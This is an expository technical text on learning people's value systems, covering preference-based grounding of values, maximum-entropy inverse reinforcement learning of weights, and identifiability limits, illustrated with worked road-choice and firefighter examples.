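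The factor *b* has to be the same for all values. If the network halved the sustainability scores and left efficiency alone, Marta's weights would give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, and her agent would pick the wrong road. Proposition 1 rules this out, because it gives *b* = 1 for every value. The exact grades fix the scale, since a grade of 0.69 means a gap of 0.8, not 0.4 or 1.6.

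Unequal factors do less harm if an algorithm later estimates each person's weights using the same faulty grounding. With halved sustainability scores, weights of 2 and 2 would reproduce Marta's totals. Her agent would then choose the right road but report that she cares equally about time and fuel. If she corrected it by stating her real ratio of 2 to 1, fuel would count for too little in its totals.

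Proposition 3 extends the guarantee to trajectories that nobody has compared. It assumes that the true and learned rewards are both weighted sums of *p* features of each step (*p* here is not the network's prediction). It uses a matrix with one row for each of *p* + 1 trajectories. Each row contains the trajectory's total for each feature, and the matrix has an extra column of ones. If this matrix has rank *p* + 1, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, then minimising the loss over comparisons among these trajectories gives *R̂* = *R*.

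Suppose fuel use depends on two features, so that three roads are enough:

| | Km in congestion | Km in flowing traffic | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 30 | 100 | −2.0 |
| Highway | 8 | 160 | −1.2 |
| Country road | 4 | 140 | −0.9 |

The learner sees the kilometres and the judge's grades, but not the last column. A grade of 0.69 for the highway against the city means a gap of 0.8, and 0.57 for the country road against the highway means a gap of 0.3. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the scores per kilometre in congestion and in flowing traffic, then

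−22θ₁ + 60θ₂ = 0.8

−4θ₁ − 20θ₂ = 0.3.

The only solution is θ₁ = −0.05 and θ₂ = −0.005. A road that no judge has seen, with 20 congested and 120 flowing kilometres, therefore scores −1.6.

The general proof works the same way. By Proposition 1, the learned totals can differ from the true totals only by a constant. If that constant were not zero, some combination of the features would add up to the same nonzero number on all *p* + 1 trajectories. The column of ones would then be a combination of the feature columns, which the rank condition rules out. So the constant is zero, and the remaining equations have only one solution for the *p* weights.

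The rank condition fails when features always vary together. If every road in the sample had four flowing kilometres for each congested one, no number of comparisons would show which kind of driving wastes fuel. This is the extreme case of a problem Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about, that spurious correlations in the data could link a value to the wrong attribute. They also concede that in practice we generally don't know whether the rewards are linear or which trajectories to choose, so a real dataset needs far more than *p* + 1 trajectories.

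### The Firefighters and Roadworld experiments

They tested the method in two simulated environments. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. The state records the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the situation, and the firefighter's health. These five features give 400 states. (The accepted manuscript describes a version with 1,200 states, in which the agent could also move between floors.) There are two values. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. The true rewards for the five actions are:

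| Action | Condition | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | People inside | 1, minus 0.2 per level of fire and 0.1 if knowledge is good | 1.0 |
| Contain fire | Fire burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire burning, equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire burning, equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | Not ready yet | 0.5 | −0.1 |
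| Update knowledge | Knowledge poor | 1.0 | −0.5 |

A pointless action, such as evacuating an empty building, scores −1 on both values. So does any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated.

Roadworld applies the model from the road example to part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments as states. The simulation measures the value of sustainability by fuel use, comfort by a discomfort score that is higher on faster roads, and efficiency by travel time. Each measure is the segment's length multiplied by a fixed number for its road type. For example, a stretch of primary road has 30 times the discomfort of an equally long residential street but takes about a fifth of the time.

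The researchers generated the training trajectories with policies that chose a random action 80% of the time and otherwise the best action for the value in question. The data therefore included many poor decisions, which a perfect driver's trajectories would lack. The researchers used a formula to calculate every grade from the true rewards. After training, they drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked, under various weights, whether the true and learned groundings gave the same result for which trajectory was better or whether the two were tied. They treated differences of up to 0.04 as ties and repeated everything ten times.

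| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison pairs for training | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Different trajectories | 9,000 | 2,500 |
| Network | Three hidden layers | One linear layer |
| Sets of weights tested | 6 | 10 |
| Preferences preserved | 98.7% to 99.5% | 100% |

Roadworld is easier because the network receives fuel, discomfort and time as its three features, and each value is one of them. To learn sustainability, it only has to put all the weight on fuel. The rewards are linear in these three features, so by Proposition 3 four well-chosen trips would have been enough. The perfect score shows that the algorithm can pick out the right measurement from those it is given, which is much easier than discovering what a value means.

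In Firefighters, the features interact. Having the equipment ready raises the professionalism of aggressive suppression from 0.3 to 0.6, but lowers that of preparing the equipment from 0.5 to −1. Adding a fixed bonus for readiness can't produce both changes, so the network has to learn how the features combine. Its task was made easier by limiting its output to between −1 and 1, the same range as the true rewards. With human judges, nobody would know the true range in advance.

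An accuracy of 98.7% means that about 13 in 1,000 random pairs are ranked wrongly. The error rate could well be higher in a negotiation, where the last few options often have similar scores and a small scoring error is enough to reverse their order.

These percentages also measure agreement with a formula that may be wrong. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that evacuating people is less professional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. Yet in their table of rewards, good knowledge lowers the professionalism of an evacuation by 0.1. In a low fire, a well-informed firefighter scores 0.7 and a poorly informed one 0.8. The sign appears to be reversed, and a network that learned the table perfectly would reproduce the mistake.

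### Where the grades could come from

A formula can output a grade of 0.69, but a person asked how much greener the highway is is unlikely to answer to two decimals. Long trajectories require even more precision, because two firefighters' scores can differ by 10 or more over 50 steps. A gap of 10 corresponds to a grade of 0.99995 and a gap of 12 to 0.999994, so a judge would need five or six decimals to tell the two gaps apart. Dividing all the scores by 10 would change these grades to 0.73 and 0.77. This is harmless by Proposition 2, as long as the divisor is the same for every value.

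Where precise grades are unavailable, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate both trajectories on a scale from 1 to *X* and putting the ratings into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores. Suppose a judge uses a scale from 1 to 5:

| | City | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 4 | 3 |
| Sustainability | 2 | 4 |
| Marta's total (2 to 1) | 10 | 10 |

These ratings put the roads in the right order on each value, but they no longer show Marta's preference for the highway. They stretch the gaps by different factors, from 0.3 to 1 for efficiency and from 0.8 to 2 for sustainability. Estimating her weights from her trips could compensate for the different factors, but not for the rounding. If the judge also gives the country road a 4 for sustainability, the road loses its advantage over the highway, and no choice of weights can restore it.

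Only the gap between the two scores in each pair matters, so a judge can score each pair independently. But the gaps may then be inconsistent. For example, if the highway beats the city by 2 points, the country road beats the highway by 1, and the country road beats the city by 4, no set of scores fits all three gaps. Proposition 1 then no longer applies, and training finds scores that fit the gaps only approximately.

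The amount of work is another obstacle. At one minute each, 10,000 comparisons would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say the limited supply of expert judgements is a drawback of the method. They want to reduce the data it needs, for example through active learning, in which the algorithm selects the next question. In separate work on groups, they use only yes-or-no comparisons or answers of "indifferent".

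### Whose understanding the experts represent

The framework assumes that experts can supply examples of what a value means in a given society, but knowing the facts isn't enough to determine that meaning. An engineer can measure how much fuel it takes to drive a road, but the people who use the word "sustainability" should decide whether it also includes noise in the villages along the way. If fire chiefs graded professionalism and the residents of the building had a different idea of it, the algorithm would learn the chiefs' version and apply it to both groups. The two communities that used uHelp similarly disagreed about what fairness meant.

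Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest combining many people's preferences or ratings into a consensus grade for a society. The simplest way would be to use the share of people who prefer one option, so that 69 votes out of 100 for the highway become 0.69. But this share measures how many people agree rather than how much the options differ. If all 100 people noticed that the country road burns slightly less fuel than the highway, the grade would be 1, the maximum, even though the difference is small. Averaging people's ratings of the size of the difference would avoid this, though a single average still hides any disagreement about what the value means.

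Even a study of real people may rely on the researchers' definitions of values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues analysed the choices of 388 travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two train routes nine times. The travellers never judged the routes on any value, so the researchers wrote the rules for doing so: a shorter trip is more time-efficient, a cheaper one is more cost-efficient, and a route is more comfortable if its trains run more often and it has fewer changes. The learned grounding matched these rules perfectly, but this shows nothing about what the travellers mean by comfort.

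The rules also didn't determine which route was more comfortable when one had more frequent trains but the other had fewer changes, which happened in 28% of cases. The algorithm in this study learned the grounding and the weights together, and when it fitted a single value system to all the travellers, it put 99% of the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that it did so by scoring comfort in these open cases in whatever way best predicted people's choices. Learning the grounding first, from comparisons alone, prevents this because the network isn't trained on the choices. But the network would still score the open cases, and only a judge who compared such routes could tell whether those scores are right.

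## Inferring an agent's weights from its behaviour

Once Marta's agent has a grounding, it has efficiency and sustainability scores for every road and lacks only her weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer these from trips alone. Their algorithm searches for weights that would make a simulated driver travel the way Marta does.

### A model of an inconsistent driver

An algorithm that expected Marta always to take her best route would fail on the day she collected her prescription in the centre. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a model in which better routes are more likely but no route is impossible. If *G*(τ) is the list of a route's value scores and *w* the list of weights, the probability of the route is

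*P*(τ) = exp(*w* · *G*(τ)) / *Z*(*w*),

where *w* · *G*(τ) is the weighted total and *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every possible route. With only two routes, this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to Marta's totals. Weights of 2 and 1 give totals of −5.4 for the highway and −5.6 for the city, so the model predicts the highway on 55% of her trips.

The method's name comes from entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Many distributions over routes reproduce the average travel time and fuel use of a person's trips. The one with the highest entropy favours no route more than those averages require, and it has the exponential form above.

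Weights of 20 and 10 rank the roads in the same order as weights of 2 and 1, but they predict that the person will take the highway on 88% of trips. In this model, the ratio between the weights represents a person's priorities, and their overall size represents how consistently the person follows those priorities. The learning algorithm distinguishes between the two pairs of weights, although the value system framework treats them as equivalent.

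### From guessed weights to predicted trips

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to rewards that a neural network computes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt this version, but their network for the weights is a single linear layer with one number per value, so it amounts to Ziebart's weighted sum. The algorithm works as follows:

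1. It starts with weights between 0 and 1 and uses them to merge the value rewards into one reward for each state and action.
2. It computes the policy that this reward implies.
3. It calculates how often that policy would take each action in each state, and compares this with how often the observed person did.
4. It adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, then repeats the process with the new weights.

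Listing every route to compute the policy would take far too long, because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. A procedure called soft value iteration avoids this by working backwards from the destination:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + expected *V*(*s′*)

*V*(*s*) = log Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)).

Here *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, *V* is the value of being in *s*, and π is the probability of each action. When Marta's routes are split into segments, the centre has a reward of −3.2 and the main stretch of the highway has a reward of −2.0. Adding the rewards of the roads leading to each gives *Q* = −5.6 for setting off towards the city and −5.4 for the highway. *V* at the start is then −4.80, and the probability of taking the highway is exp(−5.4 + 4.80), or 0.55, as before.

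*V* is higher than either *Q* because a junction with two decent continuations counts for more than a junction with one. This changes the probabilities when routes overlap. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that rates each turn only by its best continuation would give the separate route a 50% probability and the other two 25% each. Soft value iteration gives each route a probability of one third.

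The algorithm then works forwards to predict visits. It starts with all the probability at the origin and passes it along the roads according to π, which gives the expected number of times the driver takes each action in each state.

### One update by hand

Suppose Marta takes the highway on 11 of 20 trips, and the algorithm starts with a weight of 1 on each value. The highway's total is −3.3 and the city's is −3.8, so the model predicts the highway on 62.2% of trips instead of the actual 55%. This overestimates highway visits by 0.072 per trip and underestimates city visits by the same amount.

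The algorithm multiplies each error by the road's scores and adds up the results:

- Efficiency: 0.072 × (−2.1) − 0.072 × (−1.8) = −0.022
- Sustainability: 0.072 × (−1.2) − 0.072 × (−2.0) = 0.058

It then multiplies these sums by a step size, here 5, and subtracts the results from the weights. The weight on efficiency rises to 1.11 and the weight on sustainability falls to 0.71. This is the right direction, since Marta took the faster road more often than the model predicted.

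| Updates | Efficiency | Sustainability | Predicted highway trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 55.9% |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 55.1% |
| Many | 1.12 | 0.67 | 55.0% |

The final weights predict Marta's trips perfectly, but their ratio is 1.67 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. With two roads, the algorithm has only one proportion to match, and many pairs of weights match it. If the country road were also available, Marta's weights would imply 34% of trips through the city, 41% on the highway and 25% on the country road. Only weights of 2 and 1 would reproduce all three figures.

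### Why the update compares visits

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the observed trips most probable. The logarithm of a trip's probability is

log *P*(τ) = *w* · *G*(τ) − log *Z*(*w*).

If the weight on value *i* increases slightly, the first term grows at a rate of *A*ᵢ(τ), the trip's score on that value. The second term, log *Z*(*w*), grows at a rate of

Σ exp(*w* · *G*(τ′)) *A*ᵢ(τ′) / *Z*(*w*) = Σ *P*(τ′) *A*ᵢ(τ′),

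which is the average score that the model predicts. Averaged over all the observed trips, the slope is therefore the observed average score minus the predicted one. Marta's 20 trips average −1.965 on efficiency and the starting weights predict −1.987. The difference is 0.022, the same figure as in the update by hand, with the sign reversed because the algorithm subtracts it.

A route's score is the sum of its step rewards, so the average score across routes depends only on how often each step occurs. The algorithm can therefore compare visits instead of whole routes. Wulfmeier and colleagues use the same difference in visits as the error signal they pass back through a neural network.

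When transitions are certain, the negative log-likelihood is convex, so small steps downhill lead to the best fit. At the best fit, the predicted averages equal the observed ones. Marta's total is a weighted sum of these averages, so a policy that matches them would earn her the same expected total as her own trips, whatever her true weights are. This is reassuring if a program only has to drive as she does, but a negotiating agent also has to judge options she has never chosen, and that depends on the weights themselves.

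*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that when outcomes are uncertain, multiplying the route formula by the transition probabilities makes the modelled agent seek risks. For example, suppose a driver can take a shortcut that scores −1 half the time and −11 otherwise, or a safe road that always scores −4. The shortcut averages −6, so soft value iteration gives it a probability of 12%. The simpler formula gives it 91%, because it treats the lucky outcome almost as if the driver could choose it. Wulfmeier and colleagues average over the next states, as soft value iteration does, which avoids this mistake. The mistake would matter for Piet, who risks meeting a patrol when he enters the centre.

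An unrepresentative small sample can still distort the algorithm's estimates. Gleave and Toyer point out that one step in the mathematics requires the observed transitions to follow their true probabilities, which a finite sample may not do. If patrols stop one car in five but happened to stop Piet on three trips out of five, his trips would contain more detours than his choices alone explain. By matching the averages of those trips, the algorithm would partly attribute the extra detours to his values.

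### Recovering the weights of simulated agents

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents whose weights they had chosen. In Firefighters, six agents differed in how they weighted professionalism and proximity. With the learned grounding, the algorithm inferred weights of (0.201, 0.800) for an agent whose true weights were (0.2, 0.8), and every inferred weight was within 0.002 of its true value. The learned value systems agreed with the true ones on 99.2% to 99.6% of random pairs of trajectories. With the true grounding, agreement was nearly complete, so the remaining errors came from the learned grounding rather than the weights.

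In Roadworld, the algorithm reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers exactly, in every repetition. The weights were less accurate, as these five drivers show. Each list gives sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order:

| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
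| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to a correlation between values. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so shifting weight from efficiency to sustainability may not change the best route. If the two were always exactly proportional, nobody could tell from a driver's trips which one the driver cared about.

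Much of the correlation probably arises because every cost in the simulation grows with distance, so a detour usually adds both fuel and time. Per kilometre, the costs are not that closely linked, since a secondary road uses a quarter less fuel than a primary road but takes 3.5 times as long.

Another cause is that the Roadworld drivers always take their best route. Once the guessed weights produce the right routes, the difference in visits is zero and the weights stop changing, even if other weights that produce the same routes are closer to the truth. (Soft value iteration gives every road some probability, so an exact match implies that the learned policy was deterministic here too.) The simulated firefighters choose partly at random, and how often they take their second-best action indicates how close it is in value to the best. This provides information about the weights that the drivers'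 behaviour does not.

The errors are harmless if the learned weights are only used to plan trips on the same map. They would matter in a negotiation where fuel and time don't vary together. The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability, but an agent with the learned weights would give up a third of a unit of efficiency to gain one unit of sustainability.

### How much the simulations prove

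The firefighters' policies came from soft value iteration, the same procedure that the algorithm uses to predict behaviour. The algorithm therefore only had to find two numbers in a formula that already had the correct form. Its near-perfect recovery of the weights shows that the optimisation works and that small errors in the grounding have little effect on the result. The method may not work as well on a person who chooses in some other way, which this experiment didn't test.

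Marta could be such a person. Suppose she always takes the highway, and the algorithm models her choices as being as random as the firefighters'. No finite weights predict the highway on 100% of trips, so every update raises the weight on sustainability and lowers the weight on efficiency. With equal starting weights and the same step size as before, the weight on efficiency drops below zero after five updates. If the algorithm kept the weights from becoming negative, it would infer that Marta cares only about fuel, although she gives time twice as much weight. With a deterministic model, the algorithm would stay at the equal starting weights, because they already select the highway.

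Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also gave the algorithm more information than an observer would have. The algorithm is designed to count visits in recorded trajectories, but in the experiments they calculated the visit frequencies from the agents' true policies, which is equivalent to watching each agent forever.

Their figures give an idea of how much this helped. Moving 0.2 of the weight from proximity to professionalism raises an agent's average professionalism by only about 0.13. For the same agent, that average varied by about 0.04 between batches of 1,000 simulated trajectories. With 100 trajectories, it would vary about three times as much, roughly as much as it changes when the weight is moved. Weights estimated from 100 real shifts could therefore easily be off by 0.1, even if the firefighters followed the model perfectly.

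Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS recordings of trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and fitted one set of weights to all the drivers. The 22 features included miles on each type of road and the number of left and right turns. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the predicted route matched 79% of the actual route's distance on average, and it matched at least 90% on 53% of trips. Predicting the fastest route instead gave 72% and 43%.

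Even with this improvement, the match is far from the perfect one in Roadworld. The taxi drivers' true weights are also unknown, so the study can test predictions of where they go but not estimates of what they value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect trajectories of real people to be fairly easy to collect, and they list tests on real sequential decisions as future work.

### Asking questions as well as watching

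A well-chosen question could help distinguish a driver's weight on fuel from their weight on time when trips can't. For example, a driver could be asked to choose between two equally comfortable roads, one of which saves a lot of fuel but takes slightly longer. The driver in the first row of the table would pick the faster road, but the learned weights favour the slower one if the difference in fuel is more than about three times the difference in time.

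*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines observation with questions. It first learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's while the imitator learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. A person then compares pairs of trajectories, and the method uses the answers to learn how to weight the experts' rewards. A designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task.

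Peschl and colleagues maintain a probability distribution over all possible weights rather than a single estimate. After each answer, they multiply the probability of each set of weights by the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer under those weights, so weights that predicted the opposite answer become less likely. To choose the next question, they look for a pair of trajectories where either answer would rule out many weights. A question scores badly if nearly all plausible weights predict the same answer. A weakness of this rule is that two identical trajectories get the highest possible score, because both answers are predicted to be equally likely, even though comparing them reveals nothing about the weights.

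In one simulation, an agent could rescue six people or spend time at a fire extinguisher. The simulated judge put rescues first and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 50 demonstrations of rescuing and 25 questions, the agent saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps there. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the single-reward method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward for extinguishing.

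In another simulation, two demonstrators had different goals, but both avoided stepping on vases. Peschl and colleagues then gave 25 answers, always preferring the trajectory with more broken vases, and the agent still learned to break fewer. Non-negative weights can change the balance between the demonstrators' rewards, but they cannot reverse a preference that all the demonstrators share. This protects against malicious answers only if every demonstrator behaved safely.

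Random answers did more harm. In a delivery task, replacing 10% of the answers with random ones sharply increased the gap between the requested and actual balance of goals. But even with 30% random answers, the chosen questions did slightly better than randomly selected questions with perfect answers. All the judges in these tests were programs, so how well people would do is still unknown.

For a negotiating agent, the main limitation is that the weights refer to experts rather than values. Marta can learn nothing about fairness or privacy from a weight of 0.6 on "the first expert" unless that expert demonstrated exactly one value. Value system learning avoids this by fixing the grounding first, and the questions in MORAL could then be about weights on named values. *LEMUR* (2026) instead learns both the objectives and the policy from several teachers' conflicting preferences, without demonstrations.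 Its teachers were also scripted, except in a small experiment with people.

### Telling rules from preferences

If an algorithm's model omits the diesel ban, the algorithm wrongly infers from Piet's obedience that he is concerned about fuel. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to infer such constraints from the behaviour of many people. They assume that everyone obeys the same constraints but that different types of people have different weights.

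The method alternates between estimating how likely each trajectory is to come from each type of person, fitting weights for each type with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and adding bans on states. To choose a ban, it tests whether banning each state that nobody visited would make the observed behaviour more probable. It adds the ban that increases this probability most and continues until the improvement falls below a threshold.

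Suppose drivers have three equally good routes and nobody takes the one through the centre. Without a ban, the model gives each observed trip a probability of one third. Adding a ban on the centre raises this to one half, which increases the log-likelihood by 0.41 per trip. Shah and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 2. Their method would add this ban with a threshold of 0.05 but not with one of 0.5.

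The tests used small grids and two types of simulated traveller, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. Neither could enter water. From ten unlabelled trajectories of each type, the method found the forbidden water tiles and each type's favourite terrain. It also classified some ordinary tiles as forbidden because no traveller had happened to cross them. On a five-by-five grid, the method's mean squared error for constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods, which assume that all demonstrations come from the same type of expert.

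Allowing for two types contributed little to this result. On a combined measure of missed and false constraints, where 1 is perfect, the version with two types scored 0.907 over 50 repetitions and a version with one type scored 0.891. Both scores varied by more than 0.12 between repetitions. Representing each person still requires separate weights, but these tests give only weak evidence that separate weights help to find the constraints.

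If the method were applied to Marta and Piet under the diesel ban, it could mark the centre as forbidden and stop treating Piet's detours as evidence about his values. It would make the same inference if there were no ban and every driver preferred the highway. If even one driver ignored the ban, the method would not mark the centre as forbidden, because it considers only places that nobody visited. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle rules that people sometimes break. A transition function can represent such rules, but only if someone supplies the probability of getting caught.

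## What behaviour leaves undetermined

In Roadworld, the algorithm matched every driver's routes and still got some of the weights wrong. More trips on the same map would not have helped, because different weights can lead to identical choices.

### The region of weights that fits

With two values, one number describes a person's priorities. Let *w* be the weight on efficiency and 1 − *w* the weight on sustainability, so that Marta's ratio of 2 to 1 means *w* = 0.667. Compared with the city route, the highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability. Choosing it therefore implies that

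0.8(1 − *w*) > 0.3*w*,

which means that *w* is below 8/11, or 0.727. On another trip, Marta takes a motorway instead of an old main road. The motorway is 0.4 better on efficiency and 0.5 worse on sustainability, so 0.4*w* > 0.5(1 − *w*), and *w* is above 5/9, or 0.556.

Every number between 0.556 and 0.727 is equally consistent with both choices. Repeating the same trips doesn't narrow this range, and a new choice narrows it only if the threshold for that choice lies inside the range.

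This matters if Piet refuses the highway and Marta's agent needs a fallback. The city route is 0.7 better on efficiency than the country road and 1.1 worse on sustainability, so Marta prefers the city if *w* is above 0.611. The range includes values on both sides of 0.611, which leaves her second choice unknown. Her agent could ask her, and her answer would determine the fallback and narrow the range to between 0.611 and 0.727.

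With more values, each choice of *e* over *e′* adds one inequality:

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*A*ᵢ(*e*) − *A*ᵢ(*e′*)) ≥ 0.

For three values, the possible weights form a triangle with one value at each corner, and each inequality cuts off a piece along a straight line. If one option is better than another at every corner of the remaining region, it is better everywhere inside that region. An agent can therefore check whether an offer is safe to accept without knowing the exact weights.

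However, some choices leave a value's weight undetermined. If privacy is the third value and all the roads Marta has used score the same on it, her trips limit only the ratio between her weights on time and fuel. Her weight on privacy could be anything from 0 to 1.

A single untypical choice, such as Marta's trip to collect her prescription, can mean that no weights fit all of a person's choices. A method that treats choices as noisy avoids this, because each choice then only makes some weights less probable and doesn't rule them out.

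### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

The region has so few dimensions because the grounding is fixed. A learner that has to infer a separate reward for every step faces much more ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They consider ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

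One of these ambiguities is potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another. It attaches a number Φ(*s*) to each state and replaces the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for going from *s* to *s′* with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1. Setting Φ to 2 at the highway entrance and to 0 everywhere else changes Marta's rewards as follows:

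| | Marta's reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Access road | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Main stretch | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| **Whole highway route** | −5.4 | −5.4 |

Both rewards lead to the same choice of route, so the shift is harmless if the agents negotiate only about whole trips. But suppose Piet offers to compensate Marta fully for one of the two stretches. Her agent should pick the access road, which is worse for her, but the shifted reward would make it pick the main stretch.

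Skalse and colleagues prove what each type of data leaves open:

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is split among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
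| Error-free rankings of whole trajectories | At least all of the previous row, and the overall scale |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The same shaping, the overall scale, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart two options are in value. This is true only if the judge's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Comparing parts of trips would also resolve the question of the two stretches, since Marta could say which one she would rather avoid.

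The first row of the table is good enough for planning trips but not for negotiating, which also requires knowing the order of the other options. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the order of all policies, since learning algorithms don't always find the best policy.

The split among outcomes matters when the environment changes. Piet's total for the city route is −9.2 if no patrol stops him and −12.8 if one does. With a 20% chance of being stopped, the average is −9.92. A false reward that gave −9.92 in both cases would predict the same behaviour. If the chance falls to 5%, his true average for the city rises to −9.38, which is better than the highway's −9.6, but an agent with the false reward would keep him on the highway. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the data place no limit on the expected reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed.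 This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so they avoid this particular ambiguity.

Even these simpler rewards leave one free number per state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove. For a noisy agent that takes action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*), one can choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state, and the reward

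*R*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*)

will produce exactly the observed behaviour. Here λ sets the amount of noise, and the sum runs over the possible next states.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Firefighters has 400 states and five actions, which makes 2,000 rewards. The five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 1,600 independent numbers, 400 too few to determine the rewards. When the grounding is known, the only unknowns are the two weights, which helps explain why the algorithm could recover them so precisely.

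*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this limit to the model, not to any particular estimation method. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions. Researchers often remove the free numbers with a normalisation, for instance by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, this selects one reward from a set of equivalent ones. The normalisation makes the answer unique, but it is no evidence that the person has that reward.

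### Scale against weight

The grounding and the weights can also compensate for each other. For any positive number *b*,

*w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ(*e*) = (*w*ᵢ/*b*) × (*bA*ᵢ(*e*)).

If a learned grounding makes all sustainability scores four times as large, weights of 2 and 0.25 give every option the same total for Marta as before, so no choice she makes could reveal which version is right.

Marta's own agent can use either version, but comparing weights between people causes problems. Marta's ratio is now 8 to 1, while Piet's is still 4 to 1 on the original scale. A mediator that used these ratios to decide who cares less about fuel, and asked that person to concede on it, would ask Marta, although she cares about it more than Piet does.

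A shared grounding with a fixed scale, which precise grades can supply, prevents this mistake.

### People who choose badly

So far, the learner has been given a model of how a person turns values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without such a model. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

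Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. This holds because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Marta could therefore be taking the highway because she wants what it offers and chooses competently. She could also want exactly the opposite and always pick the worst option by her own wishes, or she could want nothing in particular and drive there out of habit.

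An agent that tried to serve Marta without assuming anything about her planner could do great harm. For any policy it followed, some reward compatible with her behaviour would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation. Each explanation contains a reward and a planner that together generate the policy, so describing it takes roughly as much information as describing the policy, or more. An explanation in which the person always follows the policy and wants nothing adds very little to the policy's description, so it is close to the minimum. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is probably longer. Reversing both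 the wishes and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the opposite wishes are about as simple as the real ones. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable one.

Observing someone in more environments does not necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they plan, and that it can't derive these from observation alone.

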